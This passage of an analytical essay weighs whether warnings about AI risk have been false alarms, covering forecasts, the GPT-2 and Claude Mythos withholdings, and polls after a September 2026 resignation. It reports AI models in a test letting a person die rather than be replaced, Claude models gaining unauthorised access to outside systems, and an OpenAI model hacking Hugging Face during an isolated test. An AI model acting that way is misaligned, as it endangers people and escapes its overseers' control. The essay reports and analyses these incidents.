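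Nobody supplied a failed prediction that met the standard. The nearest cases concerned limits on computing power. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a non-profit, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations as capable of threatening human existence if their goals were badly wrong. It wanted their developers to submit to outside audits and to withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". The lower limit was out of date before the report appeared, because Meta had already let anyone download Llama 2, which exceeded it. Training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

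A second reply said that Stop AI, a protest group, had claimed that every model trained with more than 10^23 operations risked a sudden takeover and human extinction, and had demanded that companies delete all such models. The group had supposedly since removed the claim from its website, and the writer of the reply could not confirm it. If the reply is accurate, this is the clearest false alarm among these cases. In July 2024 Meta released a version of Llama 3.1 trained with about 380 times 10^23 operations, and anyone with enough hardware could run it.

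Other replies named Hinton and Yudkowsky. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, so his prediction cannot have failed yet. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates. Several people brought up OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its model GPT-2, but the company said at the time that it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse.

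The search was too small to settle much. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the writer's call for failed predictions, and most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer, so the people most eager to supply one were the least likely to see it. The writer also set a high bar for what counted and treated Stop AI as a fringe group that others shouldn't have to answer for, but listeners may not make that distinction. Still, critics had every reason to produce a damning quotation, and none of the accusations the writer checked contained one.

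The writer also said that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, roughly by 2035.

### Asking for precautions, and warning without a date

Much of the dispute comes from treating a request for precautions as a prediction of harm. Under the cost-loss rule, it is reasonable to demand an audit that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent if the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. Someone who demands the audit because the risk is slightly above that threshold expects the harm not to happen, so its absence doesn't prove them wrong.

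Listeners sometimes treat a demand as a forecast, and they have some reason to. They can infer from it how likely the speaker thinks the danger is, because few people would call for drastic measures against a remote one. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should be ready to bomb data centres that broke an international ban on large training runs, which makes sense only for someone who thinks disaster is likely. The request for a six-month pause was far milder and implied far less. A limit as low as 10^23 operations falls in between. It was a poor judgement about which models were dangerous, and critics can fairly hold it against the people who proposed it, even if it was not a forecast.

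Admitting uncertainty openly makes campaigners' work harder. Some argue that a message full of "might" and "possibly" will never move a government to act fast, and that campaigners who honestly put the chance of doom at 90% should say so and accept the damage to their reputation if the world survives. Others who fear extinction were already worried in 2023 that the warnings would look silly by 2028, just as the danger was becoming acute, and wanted every warning to stress that the timing was unknown.

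Undated warnings draw a different complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, so it can't be tested on today's systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily companies would get language models to be friendly, and then maintained that their theory had allowed for it. All three critics work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a stake in the answer.

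The complaint is partly right. The book's title is a conditional forecast that nobody can check until somebody builds the AI it describes. As readers of the essay replied, an argument can be sound without having been tested, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems capable enough to carry it out. But people could defend a bad argument just as well with the same reply. The public comes to trust a theory when it makes risky predictions about things that happen sooner.

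The Brier score, which forecasters commonly use, gives a more exact answer to Mueller's joke about being 90% right. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, one of 10% scores 0.01 and one of 90% scores 0.81. The sceptic who said 1% beats the person who said 10%, but by so little that one question can't show who is the better forecaster. Showing that takes dozens of questions with dates, answered by the same people.

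### Forecasts with dates

Few people who warn about AI have made many dated forecasts, but there are some prominent ones. Several are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do whatever people can. The entries for Musk, Aschenbrenner and Hassabis come from *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
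| Elon Musk | AGI by the end of 2026 | This month, though nobody has agreed on a test |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | 2030 |
| Dario Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | May 2030 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |

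In December 2026 all of them are still open. Amodei made the jobs forecast in May 2025 and added that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. Unemployment did not reach that level in the first year, but four-fifths of the forecast period remained. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Russell’s Teapot* lists mass unemployment among the "unfalsifiable predictions" of AI executives. That is too harsh on a forecast with a number and a deadline, though Amodei said only "could", so he would not strictly be wrong if it didn't happen.

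*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, offers much more to check. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI speeds up its own development and becomes superhuman, with one ending in which people slow the race down and another in which they don't. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but thought AGI was more likely than not to come later, which the title doesn't make clear. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same team at the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years away would take about three years (2 ÷ 0.65).

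The team's own forecasts moved later during 2025, and Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Daniel Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. AI's programming skill then grew faster than the team had expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The estimate is for when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

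A larger change came in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this is five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the five-month lead is uncertain. But Sacks's verdict of August 2025, and that of a White House colleague who called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", came much too soon.

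A team that revises its forecasts in both directions as evidence comes in is forecasting well, but the public might understandably hear only that doom was coming, then postponed, then coming again. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* criticizes such "noisy swings in sentiment" and argues that AI itself steadily became more useful.

### Warnings that came true

Critics who count failed predictions should also count the correct ones, and there are many about AI capability. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, worked on the models for *AI 2027* but thought the scenario was far-fetched. A year later, its forecasters found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Their judgement carries more weight than that of the scenario's writers because they had expected slower progress.

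Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, has a mixed record. A running scorecard that a reader set up in 2026 lists its predictions about growth in AI abilities, computing power and investment as on track. It lists the prediction that freely available models would fade as wrong, since Chinese ones are only months behind the best. *How did Leopold do* calls revenue the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner expected a company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 and the best figure that spring was $60 billion. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, with the deadline still months away.

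Other forecasters have also moved their estimates towards the early dates. According to the two-year scorecard's rough estimate, experts' middle estimate for AGI went from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. This shift is weaker evidence than an event, because experts can all be wrong together. But the people who warned early that AI might come sooner than the field believed have so far looked more accurate than the field.

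Successes and failures are both easy to cherry-pick, so the fairest records grade every prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. It scored 33 of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Most had nothing to do with catastrophe, but they offer a useful standard for judging AGI forecasts, because specialists predicting only a year ahead were wrong a third of the time.

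None of these correct predictions was about a catastrophe. They make it more believable that the people giving warnings understand how fast AI is improving, but those people could still be wrong about what a more capable AI would do. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus thinks that even the talk of rapid progress did harm, because it gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that it had to have their products. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI does arrive. The essay also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception", though the record since 2025 does not support this for predictions about the pace of AI.

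The most relevant hits would be early, mild cases of the behaviour that is supposed to make AI dangerous. Steve Omohundro, another signatory of the pause letter, argued in 2008 that a sufficiently advanced AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself, since it could not reach the goal if someone switched it off. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic later used as a test, models from several companies let a person die rather than be replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares cite that result in support of their theory. Barnett and his co-authors reply that self-preservation is a very human motive, that such harmful behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill anyone. Omohundro did not say when or how often such behaviour should appear, so his argument counts as a hit only in the loosest sense.

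## Two models called too dangerous to release

Critics often cite OpenAI's decision to partly withhold its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 as a false alarm about AI. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. No major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous in the seven years between, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The two cases are the closest example in AI of one alarm following another, and they offer a small test of whether the first made people discount the second.

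### What OpenAI feared in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version of the model, because people might use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The misuses it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It did not mention extinction or any danger from the model acting on its own.

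The announcement was tentative. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted at the time that the phrase had spread through the press, and in 2026 The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still quoted it as OpenAI's own.

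Researchers immediately disagreed about the decision. The Gradient, an AI magazine, ran a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after the announcement, made a case for release. The digital rights group EFF did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern who had been shocked by the quality of the model's writing, discussed accusations that the company wanted hype. These accusations came within weeks of the announcement, too early for a failed prediction to have caused them.

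In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each. The first version had been 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, one half the full size in August, and the complete model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large, so withholding the model could delay the spread of such models only briefly.

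OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full model, but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted the model to write extremist propaganda.

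GPT-2 was a false alarm in the broad sense that the harm did not follow, probably because its writing was too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more coherent. The Decoder suggests that the harm did not follow partly because alternatives were already available, but people could have used those alternatives to do the same harm. Mass-produced text did become a nuisance years later, with much better models. By 2026, the volunteers who maintain free software were complaining about a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports.

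### What Anthropic claimed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the AI model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can use such flaws to steal data, disrupt systems or take control of them. *Project Glasswing* claimed that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also said that other AI developers would soon have similar models, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

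Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software could do the same. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but said it wanted to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous uses.

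| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 February 2019 | 7 April 2026 |
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation and spam on a large scale | More frequent and destructive cyberattacks |
| Evidence at the time | Samples of text and test scores | Some flaws already fixed, and a count of thousands more |
| Early access to the full model | Research and security partners, from May | About 50 organisations, from the start |
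| Wider release | The full model after nine months, for anyone to download | A model of the same class after two months, with safeguards |

Outsiders could check very little of this at first, because developers had not yet fixed about 99% of the flaws and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic described a few that developers had fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. For others it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known.

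Security specialists complained that the published evidence was incomplete. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Davi Ottenheimer found no count of vulnerabilities in the 244-page technical document that accompanied the model, and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities rested on just 198 manual reviews.

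A random sample of 198 findings would have been large enough. If reviewers had confirmed 90% of them, the margin of error would have been about 4 points. The missing false-positive rate was a more serious gap, because a program that flags enough harmless code can report thousands of vulnerabilities even if few are real.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. If the others are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. Even if only half were, the total would be about 3,100, so "thousands" was probably accurate.

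Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, was less impressed after almost five months. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed 202 of 26,153 findings, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Among flaws that both the AI and the software's maintainers had rated, the AI called 91.5% serious, while the maintainers called 51.3% serious. Anthropic's own tallies were also inconsistent, with a dashboard listing 421 fixes.

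The small share of fixes reflects the speed of human work more than the model's accuracy, since Anthropic had passed along only about a tenth of its findings. The withdrawals are more of a problem. They make up 9% of the 2,736 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which would fit its latest claim that 91.4% are real only if reviewers had not already removed the errors before listing them. The gap in the severity ratings is harder to explain away, and suggests that the announcement made the average flaw sound worse than it was.

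### What outsiders found when they tested it

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had early access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

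The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

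Some critics thought other models could do much the same. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, cited an experiment in which eight small, cheap models all detected one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. A reader pointed out that the experimenters had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, instead of having them search the entire program.

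How much Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the test. Newport also observed that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a standard security benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which looks like steady progress. But on another of Anthropic's tests, which The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 produced working attacks on a web browser twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The security researcher Philo Groves noted that the browser attack required someone to switch off some of the browser's usual protections first.

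The British results make Schneier's denial hard to accept for April, though at least one other model soon caught up with Mythos, as Anthropic had predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially beat that trend.

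### "Scare, hype, release"

GPT-2 came up almost immediately as a reason to doubt Anthropic. In April, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bet in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", citing an analysis by the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf. He still praised Anthropic's restraint and called for government oversight. A reader asked in the comments whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2.

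Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, and the praise stopped. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses the same people of running "literally the same play for seven years: scare, hype" and eventual release. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Marcus adds that the world has not ended and that the company's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement.

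Two announcements in seven years are weak evidence of a routine, even though some of the same people were involved in both. In between, the industry mostly tested its models, added safeguards and released them. Anthropic had also never said that the world would end, and it had said from the start that it hoped to release similar models. As with GPT-2, critics were judging the company by a headline rather than by what it had said.

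However, the objection that these warnings are marketing doesn't depend on a failed prediction. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the tactic of selling through fear to the 1970s and argues that it helps companies avoid regulation. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram updates the fable of the boy who cried wolf so that the boy is also selling shares in "Wolf Inc." and hopes the villagers will put him in charge of wolves. Critics had already made this criti-hype argument about warnings of extinction, and here they apply it to a product with published prices.

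Against this, 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing the model. Partners who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million input tokens, two and a half times the later public price, but charging some 50 organisations more would hardly make up for having no other customers. Withholding the model could still have improved Anthropic's reputation, and the higher valuation may have been worth more to the company than two months of revenue. The published figures don't show which mattered more to the people who made the decision.

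A warning can serve a company's marketing and still be accurate. The developer Simon Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but he also expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted in this case. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathises with the cynics but describes the released model as so good that its rivals seemed "small and dumb" by comparison.

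Newport draws a much broader lesson, that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies say until someone independent has checked it. That rule is sensible when checking is quick, and in this case the British institute published its results within about a week of the announcement. But if Anthropic had given nobody outside the company access, people following the rule would have done nothing while other developers built similar models.

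### What happened after the wider release

Anthropic's most awkward moment came on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. On 22 May, 18 days earlier, it had said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the release followed that statement. Developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, so the defenders' head start was far from complete.

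The safeguards block help with hacking and sensitive biology, and ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that high-risk questions go to an older model instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's warning that without the safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the same terms, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) noted that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic had therefore withheld the unrestricted version, the one it had called dangerous, whereas OpenAI's final release of GPT-2 let anyone download the model and use it however they liked.

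The predicted wave of attacks had not arrived by 20 May, when Reuters published *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). One former FBI official told Reuters that most threats still didn't involve AI. But on 11 May Google had announced the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Reuters does not connect that case with Mythos. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

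This evidence does not yet show that the Mythos warning was a false alarm. Anthropic warned of what would happen if such abilities spread without safeguards, and the main developers have so far kept safeguards on. Anthropic's partners also used the time to fix vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. As with the Y2K repairs, nobody can observe the attacks that those fixes prevented, but a company that had exaggerated the danger would also benefit from that lack of evidence.

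### Whether the people who had to act discounted it

Officials and banks took the warning seriously rather than dismissing it as a repeat of earlier ones. Ingram reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an emergency meeting with bankers, and that regulators and major banks in Canada and Britain held similar ones. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said that testing for AI risks had intensified. By early May the White House was weighing rules on the release of new models, and bank technicians were fixing scores of weaknesses. Although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, other parts of the government were pressing for access to the model.

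Their response is weaker evidence that they believed the warning than it seems. An emergency meeting costs almost nothing compared with a failure of the payments system, so the cost-loss rule would justify one even if a failure were very unlikely. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that security officers have good reason to stress the worst case even when they privately expect much less. Martin added that organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity. GPT-2 was also probably not an earlier alarm for these people. The 2019 warning was about fake news articles, which bank regulators did not have to act on, so Mythos was the first warning of its kind for many of them.

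Security professionals were calmer, but mostly for reasons unrelated to GPT-2. They already believed in the danger and so doubted that the new model changed much. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, saw "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers had overreacted to it. A researcher with early access told Reuters that for months or years AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle, and that the hard part was checking and fixing them.

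The volunteers who maintain open-source software had an experience closer to the fable. They had received so many bad AI-written bug reports that many had reason to ignore the next one. Mythos's reports were not always better. Of five findings it reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, three were false positives, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write fixes, but they didn't dispute that the flaws existed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the leading developers of Linux, said that AI reports had been so obviously wrong that they were funny, until about a month before he spoke, when "the world switched" and the reports became good. He changed his mind within weeks because he could open each report and check whether the bug was there.

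## The warnings of September 2026 and what followed

A warning of human extinction is hard to check, so listeners judge it largely by who gives it and what that person stands to gain. The warnings of September 2026 came from inside the companies that build the most advanced AI.

### The resignation and the replies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social media site X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

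Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

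Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems follow human goals and values) at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes his post on the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The headline gives this as 10%, although Hubinger put it above 10%. He considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about later ones that could improve themselves. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

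This was a personal estimate, and the post did not explain how he reached it. Unlike the open letters of 2023, it has a time limit. But if the first few years pass without a disaster, that will be especially weak evidence against the estimate, because Hubinger's view of existing models implies that the risk is smaller now than it will be later.

Other researchers agreed with Coxon. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, the researcher who appeared in the Montana campaign ad, said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable". But a handful of posts cannot establish Coxon's claim, which was about "the people building AI" in general.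 Employees who thought the danger was remote had less reason to post, and might not have wanted to contradict their colleagues in front of 100 million people.

The warnings also followed related news over the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated test. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. Also in July, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter urging the US government to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

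On 12 September Dario Amodei published a three-part plan for slowing the industry down. Anthropic committed to the first part regardless of what its rivals did, promising outside evaluators permanent access to the company at the same level as employees. Elon Musk and Sam Altman immediately endorsed the plan, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026).

### How politicians responded

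Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already proposed a moratorium on data centres, so his response is poor evidence that the warnings changed his mind. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes another senator, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Darren Jones, a former British minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligent AI, and the European Commission wanted global rules.

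President Trump rejected the warnings, but his reasons changed over twelve days. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had concerns about human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, and said his worry was losing to China, which he put about a year behind (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Three days later he blamed the concerns on unnamed opponents, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026).

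In a post on 14 September, Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) covers his attack on Amodei's call for a slowdown. A week later, he attributed the warnings to "the same people" who had once said "We'll all be dead", as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports.

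Only the last of these is an accusation of crying wolf. The others are about priorities or motives, and Trump could have made them in response to a first warning. He dismissed the danger before he brought up past predictions, so they were probably not his reason, though they may still persuade other people. The accusation would be stronger if he had named a prediction that failed, but the best-known warnings, those of 2023, did not say that anyone would be dead by a particular date.

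### What the polls asked

The 63% in the Common Dreams headline comes from a Politico poll. Public First, a London firm that shares its name with the American campaign network, surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the 63% comprises 17% who called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity almost certain, 20% who called it significant and 26% who called it moderate.

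"Fear" is a strong word for this result, because two-fifths of the 63% chose only "moderate". Without them the figure is 37%. In June, a smaller share of registered voters, 27%, told The Argument that extinction was likely, but a risk can be "significant" without being likely, so the two polls can't show that belief rose over the summer.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
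| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| The Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | Very serious to 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

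Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The question was only about a potential threat, so the figure is not comparable with the 45% in YouGov's long series on extinction.

On 10 September YouGov also asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% could reasonably give either answer, so the question is a poor measure of how much risk people see. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after the week's warnings.

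Support for stopping AI depended heavily on the choices people had. When Politico offered two, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans also want to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over full speed therefore seem to want something in between. Either way, the public is closer to Amodei's plan than to the president's position.

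Trump's own voters held views fairly close to those of the rest of the country. Politico conducted its poll while he was talking of a conspiracy, and still found that 60% of those who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Even the pause had support from 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters. His dismissals may have reassured some supporters, but most did not share his view that there was nothing to worry about.

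### What a before-and-after comparison can show

In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. On the same question in the September poll, the figure was 53%. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of nearly 6 points and a rise of nearly 2. This rules out a large overall increase in expected harm from spring to autumn, but not a small one.

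It also doesn't show how the warnings affected opinion, because other events in those six months could have changed it too. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and then released a similar model, the companies disclosed their hacks, and an election campaign filled with ads about data centres. If the warnings raised expectations of harm by 4 points while good experiences with chatbots lowered them by 6, pollsters would record a fall of 2 points.

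Researchers deal with this by adding a control group of similar people who didn't hear the warnings. They subtract the change in that group from the change among people who did hear them. If concern rose from 50% to 60% among people who heard the warnings and from 50% to 57% in the control group, the warnings would account for 3 points of the 10-point increase.

In September it was hard to find people who had not heard about Coxon's resignation but were otherwise similar to those who had. The news spread quickly and widely, and people who missed it probably follow the news less. Polling the same people in the week before and the week after would have left less time for other events to affect their answers, but nobody knew that Coxon was about to resign.

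The choice of question also matters, because a person can become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life. The two concern different harms, probably in different decades. Quinnipiac's steady figure is therefore weak evidence about belief in extinction. It is stronger evidence against the idea that talk of doom turns people against AI in general. It also doesn't support the claim that another round of warnings made people dismiss AI's harms altogether, since about as many expected harm as before.

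YouGov headlined its American poll of 18–21 September with the finding that concerns were "rising quickly". The warnings could explain the rise, but the summer's hacks might have caused it even if Coxon had never posted. The two effects are difficult to separate even in principle, because the hacks presumably made many people take the warnings more seriously.

### Distrust of the people who run AI companies

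Americans have little trust in the executives who gave some of these warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had not much trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

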